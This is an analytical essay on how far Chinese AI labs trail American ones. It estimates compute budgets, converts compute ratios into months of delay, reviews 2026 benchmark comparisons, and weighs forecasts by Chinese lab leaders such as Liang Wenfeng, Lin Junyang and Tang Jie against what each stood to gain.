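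With fewer chips, a lab also has to wait longer for each training run or train a smaller model on less text. Epoch AI's estimates for models released in 2025 show a wide gap between Chinese and American training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵. OpenAI's GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵, and xAI's Grok 4 perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch labels all of these figures except Moonshot's as speculative.

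Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Every attempt takes compute, and a long programming task can take a great deal, so a lab with few chips must use fewer attempts or easier tasks. Extra compute at this stage improves capability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about a model that Z.ai released in 2026, reports that all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from more post-training of the same base model.

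Users experience the shortage as slow service. In mid-2025 the Indian newspaper Mint described usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese labs. A few days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot admitted that the model was painfully slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. Publishing the weights helps because companies with spare chips elsewhere can then run the model, but the lab loses revenue from those customers.

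Serving users also takes chips away from research. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and its users need 8,000, which leaves 12,000 for research. If usage doubles, only 4,000 are left for research, a third as many as before. The lab could turn users away, but it needs their money to pay for more chips. Chinese labs don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell how much research they give up to serve users.

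### One large training run on DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek is a useful example because figures for its chips have leaked. In July 2026, the business news service Yicai reported on minutes of the investor meeting, which neither Liang nor the company had confirmed at the time. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang also said that the largest models have roughly 800 billion active parameters (the weights used to process a given piece of text), while the most advanced Chinese models have tens of billions.

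Developers estimate the compute for a training run with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips do about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to calculate the model's prediction. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. If a lab trains a model with 800 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), it needs:

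6 × 800 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption:

20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

1.44 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 18 million seconds, or about 210 days

A model with 40 billion active parameters would take 10 to 11 days to train on the same text. A lab can repeat a ten-day run if it goes wrong. If a run takes every chip for seven months, the lab gets only one attempt in that time, cannot serve users until the run ends, and finishes with a model whose design is at least seven months old.

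DeepSeek could roughly halve the time by using 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. But the result depends heavily on which chips "H-series" refers to. If it means the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, 20,000 of them would need almost four years. The figure of 800 billion is also uncertain, because it is Liang's estimate of other companies' models.

### Why one run understates the burden

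According to the minutes, Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. But the funding came to more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The 210-day run takes about 100 million chip-hours, which would cost about $200 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The funding would pay for more than 30 such runs, so Liang's remark makes sense only if he was counting much more than a single run.

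Most of a leading lab's compute goes to work other than pretraining. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. At the late-2026 proportions, a lab would use nearly eight times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. If DeepSeek followed the 210-day pretraining run with post-training on that scale, its 20,000 chips would need about four and a half more years. The comparison is loose because the SemiAnalysis estimate covers all the models at two companies, but it shows why a lab that can barely manage the pretraining run may still be unable to build the model.

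Once a lab has trained a model, it also needs compute to serve it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 800 billion active parameters needs 20 times as much compute per token as one with 40 billion. One investor at DeepSeek's meeting remarked that even American companies can train the larger model more easily than they can offer it to users. Chinese labs therefore have a reason to keep their models small even when they could get enough chips to train larger ones.

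### Turning a compute ratio into a delay

A lab with less compute can still reach the leader's present level later, once its own compute has grown and methods have improved. Analysts combine these two kinds of growth by measuring effective compute, which counts an operation twice if better methods get twice as much out of it. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. It takes ln R ÷ ln g years to grow by a factor of R, where ln is the natural logarithm, so:

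delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

Suppose that the hardware behind leading training runs grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms triple what developers get from it. Then g is 15. According to Zhang, DeepSeek claims to work with about a twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies, so R is 20:

ln 20 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 3.00 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

The yearly gain from algorithms is the least certain number here, because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same score, and the answer changes with the test and the models they choose. The table keeps hardware growth at fivefold and varies the algorithmic gain:

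| Algorithmic gain per year | Delay if R = 10 | Delay if R = 20 | Delay if R = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 14 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |

The delay grows much more slowly than the compute ratio. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is only twice as far behind as one with a tenth, which helps explain why large differences in hardware have not left Chinese labs many years behind.

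Hardware growth is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025 imply that the largest training runs grew almost fourfold a year. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 instead gives growth of only about 1.6-fold a year, probably because OpenAI had moved so much of its effort into post-training.

The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant and that both sides learn of new methods at the same time. If American labs kept their improvements secret for six months, a follower would be using methods about 1.7 times less efficient. The effective R would then rise from 20 to 35, and the delay from 13 months to 16. If American compute grows faster than Chinese compute, the delay gets longer every year.

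The estimated delay also depends on which compute figures one compares. The ratio of the two countries' total compute, roughly six to one, gives a delay of eight months, and the ratio for training compute, 16 to one, gives 12 months. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 60 times DeepSeek's reported stock, which gives 18 months. In the minutes, DeepSeek estimates that it trails by 12 to 18 months, which is within this range. Because the growth rates are so uncertain, this agreement is weak evidence that the formula is right.

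### What testers measured in 2026

A capability lag is the time between the first American model reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

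Part of that spread comes from the timing of releases. In July 2025 an Alibaba model scored 145.3 on the index, when Google's best model scored about 146. New models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek over the next five months scored no higher, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. China would therefore have looked almost level in July and well behind in December.

The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the same Commerce Department that runs the export controls. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It treated the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

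chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to all the results and converted the abilities to a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

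On the tests that DeepSeek picked for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. The results by subject explain much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three school mathematics competitions, where the American models also came close to full marks. On a programming test that CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can't prepare for a private test, so it is better evidence of general ability. CAISI also settled on its list of tests before it had the results, so it is harder to suspect the agency of picking tests that would make a Chinese model look bad.

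The lag was shorter for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was six months behind overall, matching an American model from December 2025, and four months behind in cybersecurity, matching one from February 2026.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. But British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Arena voters can judge whether an answer is clear and helpful, but few of them test whether a model can break into software.

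Some reports give the gap in percent, although a few points near the top of a test can represent many months of work or hardly any. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a record low of 3%, based on DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that finding but adds that only three of the top 15 models on the test were Chinese.

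Even on one index, a gap in points doesn't convert reliably into a gap in months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, had been on average eight points and four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Another Epoch analysis found that the top score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. But the top score rises in jumps, so just after a jump a rival can be many points behind but only a few weeks late.

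By late November the headlines had reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the 18-point gap comes from that change. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and projects that the lag could grow to nine.

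All these comparisons use models available to the public or to outside testers, which probably makes the lag look too short. Interconnects argues that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models in-house. If an American lab holds a model back for three months and a Chinese lab for a week, a public lag of seven months means a lag of nearly ten inside the labs. Interconnects considers Z.ai's test scores genuine, but adds that the company can concentrate on fewer uses than its American rivals and probably cares a little more about public scores, because they affect its share price.

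Most of the careful measurements of the lag fall between four and eight months, which is less than the formula predicts from the ratio for training compute. If g is 15, a lag of seven or eight months corresponds to a compute ratio of only five or six. The assumed growth rates may be wrong. If they are right, Chinese labs are making up for a factor of about three in compute through greater efficiency, narrower models, quicker releases, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs.

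### Delays reported since the November rule

Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in late November 2026 that two Chinese labs expected delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One person said the new limits on rented compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters when the report came out.

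The rule can't explain much of the delay so far, because it was only days old and existing operators still had time to get a licence. Reuters' source attributed part of the delay to American companies' growing success in blocking distillation. Tom's Hardware's summary of the same report blamed the delay on reduced access to chips, which overstates what Reuters found. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The planned GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but outsiders have yet to test this.

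Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between releases could become 12 or more if the company lost all its overseas compute, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. In that case, the next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot still had some overseas compute at that point and was trying to rent more in Europe, though it had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

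A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose every Kimi model is seven months behind on the day it comes out. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows to 13 months just before the next one and averages ten. If they are a year apart, it grows to 19 months and averages 13. Other Chinese labs could fill some of the gap by releasing models in between.

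Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects US efforts to block distillation to first slow the updates between flagship models, because those updates depend on post-training. He expects US limits on rented compute to do more harm to the large pretraining runs that produce the flagships.

### How much of the lag compute explains

According to Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang told investors that computing power explained all the differences between China and the United States in talent, model capabilities and applications. He had an incentive to say this, since he was raising money that could buy chips and wanted investors to have confidence in his researchers.

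Liang seems to have contradicted this in the same meeting. In the transcript published by The Low Down, an investor asked about post-training, and Liang replied that the gap was mainly in high-quality data annotation, in which skilled people write or grade examples for the model to learn from. He said the bottleneck was time, and that neither money nor chips would speed up the work. American labs had started earlier, he said, while Chinese labs had been doing it seriously for only about half a year. He thought the Chinese labs would largely solve the problem within another year.

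In a different answer he blamed a lack of money. Expert annotation costs as much in China as in the United States, and DeepSeek could afford far less of it, so half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Perhaps he meant that money limits how much annotation DeepSeek can buy and time limits how quickly it can expand. Whether the constraint is money or time, more chips would not give DeepSeek the annotated data.

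Qian agrees that China's industry for this kind of data is at a very early stage. But Interconnects reports that the business is growing quickly, largely because American data companies sell to Chinese labs. If so, Chinese labs can buy much of the same training material as their American competitors, and this part of the lag may end sooner than the chip shortage.

A lab's ability to attract talent depends partly on its compute. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, according to research Qian cites. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. More chips would make a Chinese lab a more interesting place to work but would not close the gap in pay. Liang told investors that any shortage of talent would pass within two or three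 years as China trained more people.

China also spreads its compute across many developers. Liang said that the United States has perhaps three companies building foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, while China has far too many. If DeepSeek has 20,000 H100-equivalents, it holds less than 1% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for the whole country. A few mergers could give one Chinese lab a much larger training run even if no more chips entered China.

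Weak demand makes it harder to pay for compute of any kind. The Business Times cites Bloomberg Intelligence's view that the Chinese AI industry could stay unprofitable until 2030, with more than 1,100 language models on the market and a price war among their makers.

American companies provide a rough test of how much compute matters by itself, because export controls don't restrict what they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about seven and a half times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. An earlier xAI model, Grok 3, took nearly 90 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's R1 but scored slightly lower, because R1 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch tested did not. Estimates of training compute are rough, but errors in them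 are unlikely to account for differences this large.

Liang's claim is therefore too strong, although the shortage of compute is probably the largest single cause of the lag. It directly limits the size of training runs, and it worsens the shortages of talent and revenue. How much a lab would gain from more chips depends on what else it lacks. ByteDance has the money and the users, and could use more Nvidia chips almost immediately. DeepSeek, if the transcript is accurate, would still need about a year to catch up on annotated data.

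## What Chinese lab leaders and analysts expect

In July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek became famous abroad, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to Waves, a publication of the Chinese technology-news company 36Kr. He said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

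Liang told Waves that OpenAI was "not a god" and would not necessarily stay ahead. When the interviewer asked how long AGI would take, he said it could be two, five or ten years, and in any case within our lifetimes, but he didn't say who would build it.

He also described a weakness that more chips would not fix. He thought the real gap was between original work and imitation, not the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. He estimated that the best Chinese teams needed about four times the compute of the best foreign ones: twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. By that estimate, a lab with a tenth of an American rival's chips would in effect have had a fortieth of its compute.

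By his investor meeting in 2026, Liang was reportedly blaming a lack of resources, including capital, and DeepSeek claimed to manage with a twentieth of its American rivals' compute. If both accounts are accurate, DeepSeek had fixed much of the inefficiency within its control but still lacked hardware, and competing had become so expensive that money had become a problem too.

### Four answers at AGI-Next

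The best-known Chinese forecasts come from the AGI-Next conference, which Tsinghua University and Z.ai (Zhipu) held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Li Guangmi, who moderated the main panel, ended by asking how likely it was that in three to five years "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team". He also asked what would have to change for China to go from follower to leader. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged English translation of the event, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) is another version of the panel.

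Li asked about companies, over the period from January 2029 to January 2031. He did not mention AGI or define "most advanced". If an American company built AGI in 2028 and lost its lead to a Chinese company in 2030, the answer to Li's question would be yes even though the United States had reached AGI first.

| Panel member | Position | Probability given | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yao Shunyu | AI researcher at Tencent, formerly at OpenAI | "Quite high", no number | Chinese teams quickly reproduce and improve whatever others have proved |
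| Lin Junyang | Technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models | 20% | American labs have far more compute and spend much of it on research |
| Yang Qiang | Professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | None | China caught up in internet applications after a late start |
| Tang Jie | Founder and chief scientist of Z.ai | None | Younger Chinese researchers take more risks |

**Lin Junyang** called the question "a dangerous question" because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times Chinese compute, and that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge amount of theirs into the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

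Lin said 20% only after Li pressed him for a number, so the figure was a guess made on the spot. He called it "already very optimistic" because so many historical factors were involved. The 20% figure fits his premises. With a compute ratio of 10 to 100 and the middle assumptions used earlier for turning compute into delay, a Chinese lab would trail by 10 to 20 months, and it would have to make up that whole delay to take the lead.

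Lin did see one way this could happen. Labs that are short of chips have to design their algorithms and computing systems together, which rich labs have little reason to do, and he wondered whether a Chinese company might go further and design a model and a chip for each other. Alibaba had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 its chip team asked Lin whether models would still be Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, in three years, which is about how long a new chip takes to develop. He couldn't tell them. Models are still Transformers, and he said he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder.

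In Geopolitechs' version, Li also asked whether the widening compute gap frightened him. Lin answered that people in this field cannot let themselves be afraid, and that he could accept not being the best in the world as long as his models solved real problems.

**Yao Shunyu** was much more hopeful. ChinaTalk translates his estimate as "quite high" and Geopolitechs as "highly likely", so the strength of his claim depends somewhat on the translation. He pointed to electric vehicles and manufacturing, where Chinese companies started behind, copied what worked and then improved on parts of it.

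Yao was optimistic, but he thought that if compute turned out to be the bottleneck, China would need a breakthrough in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and better software for its own chips. Graylin's Chinese contacts expected such a machine to take five years, until the middle of 2031, which is just after the period Li asked about. Producing chips in quantity on new machines would take longer still. For Yao to be right, either the machines have to arrive sooner than those contacts expected or compute has to matter less than it does now.

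Yao thought the shortage of people willing to bet on unproven ideas might be the more important obstacle. He said Chinese researchers would take on pretraining, despite its difficulty, because others had shown it could be done. Few wanted to work on long-term memory or continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, because nobody knew whether these would work. Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked him which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm, a basic change in how developers build AI, emerged in 2027. Yao said it was probably still OpenAI.

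Yao's two answers are consistent, since one company can invent a method and another can end up using it best. His view favours an American company if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has found yet, and a Chinese one if it comes from years of refining ideas that everyone knows.

**Yang Qiang** mostly talked about applications instead of answering the question directly. He recalled that the internet began in the United States, but China caught up quickly and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected the same with AI, first in consumer products and later in products for businesses, where Chinese customers are less willing to pay. A country could do this with second-best models.

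**Tang Jie** gave the gloomiest assessment of the day in his talk before the panel. He said that some people thought China's open models had overtaken America's, but that the gap "might still be widening". On the panel he acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company labs, but said that "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us". His reasons for hope were bolder young researchers, an improving business environment, and persistence.

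Tang was also hopeful because he was confident that 2026 would bring a new paradigm. Scaling the existing one, he believed, had become so inefficient that a company could spend one or two billion and get very little. He wanted labs to measure how much intelligence they gain per unit of investment. If progress came to depend more on efficiency than on size, the chip shortage would hurt Chinese labs less. He hoped his own team would make the breakthrough but admitted it might not.

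### How a disagreement became a consensus

The Wall Street Journal covered the conference that week in an article that Mint also carried. The newspaper reported that some elite Chinese researchers had become more pessimistic and now thought China had a slim chance of catching up in the short run because of a chip bottleneck. It gave Lin's estimate as "20% or less". He had said 20%, but he called that figure very optimistic, so the paraphrase is defensible.

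The article's treatment of Yao is harder to defend because it quoted only his remark that chip-making capacity was the main bottleneck and left out his view that a Chinese company had a good chance of leading the world.

The article also presented Tang's remark about a widening gap as part of a story about chips, but in ChinaTalk's translation, the reason he gives is that most American models are closed. Chinese labs were doing well among open models, where they could see the competition, and he thought this had made them feel better about their position than they should. His exact wording is also uncertain, since the Journal reports him as saying that the gap may actually be widening, and Geopolitechs that it "may not have narrowed".

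One panelist gave a low estimate, one gave a high one and two would not give a number. Lin, Yao and Tang all described China as behind in January 2026, but they disagreed about whether it would still be behind in 2030.

### Tang Jie's reply to Elon Musk

Five months later Tang sounded far more confident. On 18 June 2026 an X user asked Elon Musk when he expected China to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, and added that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 had shortened the gap. Musk answered that China would probably get there in the first quarter of 2027. That evening Tang replied that it would not take that long, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克称中国AI明年一季度达到Fable级别 智谱首席科学家：用不了那么久* (2026).

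The South China Morning Post presented this reply as a firmer prediction, under the headline *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026). The year is a fair inference, since anything earlier than the first quarter of 2027 falls in 2026, but Tang had not named a date.

Musk and Tang were both predicting how soon a Chinese lab would match Fable 5, a model that already existed, not that China would take the lead. Musk's forecast of the first quarter of 2027 implied a lag of seven to ten months after Fable 5's release, which is about the average that Epoch AI had measured for Chinese models or somewhat longer. Tang's forecast implied a slightly shorter lag. Anthropic kept building better models in the meantime and had reached Fable 5.2 by late November.

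The two men then disagreed about what would count as catching up. *머스크 "中 AI, 내년 3월 미국 따라잡아"…칭화대 교수 "더 빨라* (윤, 2026) reports that Musk conceded a Chinese model might match Fable on tests before 2027. He thought that matching its real usefulness even by the first quarter of 2027 would be impressive. He said Anthropic had concentrated on usefulness, which showed up more in its revenue than in its test scores. Tang replied that research should focus on what intelligence is, and accepted that China was weak in AI revenue.

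Tang had a large financial interest in the question. On 22 June, the first Monday after the exchange, Z.ai's shares rose 37% in Hong Kong. They had gained more than 18-fold since the company listed on 8 January, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型水準馬斯克按讚 認為與美國差距縮小*, although it had lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 700 million. With losses that large, Z.ai depends heavily on investors' faith in its future.

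The timing may also have influenced Tang's tone. Days before the exchange, the US Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to foreigners, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model altogether. Tang had responded that science must be global and that high walls should not enclose the path to AGI.

But he had better evidence in June than in January, because independent testers had largely confirmed Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2. CAISI later put the model six months behind the American frontier. His forecast looks less likely to hold after the November rule, since the reported delay to GLM-5.5 could mean his own company moves no faster than Musk expected.

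### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

Liang's fullest account of China's position comes from a private four-hour online meeting with investors. The host asked attendees not to record it or share figures, but minutes and a transcript were circulating by late July 2026.

Several versions exist, and they give slightly different impressions. In the minutes that Zhang describes, DeepSeek believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and aims to narrow the gap to three to six months. The goal has no date, and DeepSeek would still be behind if it met it. A longer Chinese transcript, hosted by the investment site Gelonghui, includes Liang's opening talk, in which he doesn't say how many months apart the models are. He does compare chips, saying that four of Huawei's newest do the work of one Nvidia GB300 and arrive two years later.

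Liang also sounds less ambitious in the transcript than in the minutes. He told the investors that DeepSeek was not even considering competing with the United States on the largest models for now, and that this part of the gap looked hard to close. Training a model of that size would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips, not counting those needed for research. Huawei had promised DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, or 8% of what it would need for training. He thought Huawei chips might make such training possible in 2027 or 2028. Until then, DeepSeek would get as much as it could out of models with tens of billions of active parameters.

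Liang names only American companies when he discusses who will be at the very top. He expects OpenAI and Google to take turns in the lead and thinks Anthropic's advantage will soon fade. He is also certain that DeepSeek will build AGI as long as its team stays together, a view compatible with an American company getting there first. He says setbacks might delay DeepSeek by a year but would not stop it.

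Liang's idea of AGI also makes it harder to say who reached it first. He says that current models can beat people when given complete instructions and all the background, but that they can't learn a job over two months as a new employee does. Once they can, he expects them to do everything people can and to develop their own successors, with robots coming later. When an investor asked whether this process had a critical point, Liang said it did not, although progress might speed up as AI helped with the research, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026).

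If he is right, two labs a few months apart could both claim to have reached AGI first. Lin had used the term more loosely at AGI-Next, where he said that AGI was about solving the rare problems that users can't find help with anywhere else. By that standard, a lab could make progress towards AGI for years without there being a single moment when it got there.

Liang expects the differences between models to eventually become small, leaving companies to compete on cost, timing and how pleasant their products are to use. When another investor asked where Chinese companies might be stronger than American ones, Liang named cost and product, and said there might be no broader structural advantage. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* similarly interprets the minutes to mean that the United States keeps its lead in capability for now, while China becomes the world's cheap supplier of AI.

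Yicai's minutes and the Chinese transcript are both unconfirmed. They agree on some striking details, including the 20,000 chips and the 800 billion active parameters, but both may come from the same leak, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The transcript also contains garbled sentences, so single words and numbers in it are unreliable.

Liang's reported reaction is better evidence that the documents are genuine. ChinaTalk writes that he was said to be so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round and put off plans to list the company. That would be a strange response to a forgery, which he could have denied. The documents are probably broadly genuine, but the general direction of his remarks is more reliable than any exact figure, including the 12 to 18 months.

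### The mood after the November rule

Martin Lau of Tencent and Eddie Wu of Alibaba limited their warnings to their own companies, and neither said which country would win. But Wu thought Alibaba's shortage could worsen over the two years to late 2028, shortly before the period in which Yao thought a Chinese company might well lead the world.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, was blunter. He wrote an online essay called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", which circulated widely in the industry before it disappeared from the internet. Speaking to AFP for an article in The Straits Times, he described developers as worried but "not yet depressed". He thought the new rule and the American companies' measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. He also called the restrictions a huge boost for Chinese chips because the restrictions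 had made everyone more determined to switch.

Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, also expected acute pressure on the training of large models for a while. But he said the move away from American chips would become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

Others were less sure that China would avoid harm. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that top engineers might change jobs or leave the country to get access to computing power. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thought that middlemen might still rent capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. This would help for a time, although the rule also covers access through middlemen.

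AFP did not report who took down Chen's essay or why. If writers or websites remove pessimistic assessments, the opinions that stay online will be more optimistic than what people in the industry really think.

### Predictions that the controls will fail

Some Chinese observers reject the idea that export controls can decide the contest. One, an unnamed engineer, replied to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after DeepSeek's breakthrough with R1. The reply spread widely in Chinese chat groups and appears in English in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. According to the engineer, Amodei thought the United States could be left as the only leading AI power if China did not get millions of advanced chips by 2026 or 2027.

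The engineer accepted that controls made good chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs, but argued that no country could keep AI to itself because every advance builds on published research and shared code. The engineer expected capital markets, supply chains and China's work on its own hardware to eventually get around the restrictions. The engineer saw AI as more like energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, where countries compete over infrastructure, than like nuclear weapons.

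Semiconductors are an awkward example for this argument because they are the industry in which American and Dutch controls have held China back the longest, and SMIC still can't buy the machines it needs. The engineer's argument about knowledge is stronger. The engineer wrote that DeepSeek could have built a reasoning model without any data from OpenAI because the method was within reach of any capable, well-funded team.

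The engineer predicted only that no country would have a monopoly, not that China would be first, and played down DeepSeek's achievement as excellent engineering without a new scientific idea. Zhang Yi's forecast of an irreversible shift to Chinese chips and the conclusion in Hindustan Times that the new restrictions "won't work for ever" are similarly limited. All three could be right even if an American company built AGI while the controls were still effective.

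The outcome depends on when AGI arrives, as in Lee's objection to the Diffusion Rule. Liang's July 2024 estimate runs from 2026 to 2034. If AGI arrives early in that range, a control that fails in the 2030s will have lasted long enough, but if it arrives late, China may have had time to build the chip industry it lacked.

Past attempts to switch chips suggest that the earlier years will be difficult. According to the Journal's January article, DeepSeek tried Huawei's and other Chinese chips while developing its flagship model in 2025, found the results unacceptable and went back to Nvidia for some of the training. Liang told investors in 2026 that software for Chinese chips would stop being an obstacle within a year and that only supply would remain a problem.

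None of these lab leaders, investors or analysts said which country they expected to reach AGI first. Yao came closest when he guessed that OpenAI would lead the next paradigm, but he was talking about a company and a method. Lin's 20% is the only probability any of them put on Chinese leadership.

### What the speakers stood to gain

Lab leaders can use complaints about chips to support requests for state money or a larger share of Huawei's output, or to explain a disappointing model. Near the end of the AGI-Next panel, Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for real innovation, and Li then closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AGI research. A lab leader might also hope that stories of hardship would persuade Washington to relax the controls, though they could as easily persuade it that the controls are working.

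A Chinese company that boasts of overtaking Anthropic also gives American officials a reason to restrict it further, so a founder may prefer to sound a year behind. Pessimistic remarks therefore may not always reflect what founders believe. Investors create the opposite incentive, since they pay for the prospect of catching up. Z.ai and MiniMax together raised more than $1 billion in Hong Kong in the same month as the conference.

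In January, two days after his company's shares began trading, Tang said that the gap might be widening, although an optimistic speech would have been easier. In June he told Musk that China would catch up sooner than expected, which was what his shareholders wanted to hear. The January remark is more credible as a sign of what he believed, although he may have changed his mind after seeing how well GLM-5.2 performed.

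Lin had little to gain from giving a low number in public, since his employer sells AI services and the audience wanted encouragement. His complaint that customers used up most of his compute could have helped him argue for a larger research budget inside Alibaba, but he could have made that complaint without putting the odds at 20%. Yao risked less by being optimistic. This was his first public appearance since joining Tencent, so a gloomy forecast would have been a poor start, and nobody can check his answer before 2029. His remark about OpenAI and the next paradigm did not help his new employer and is probably the more candid of his two answers.

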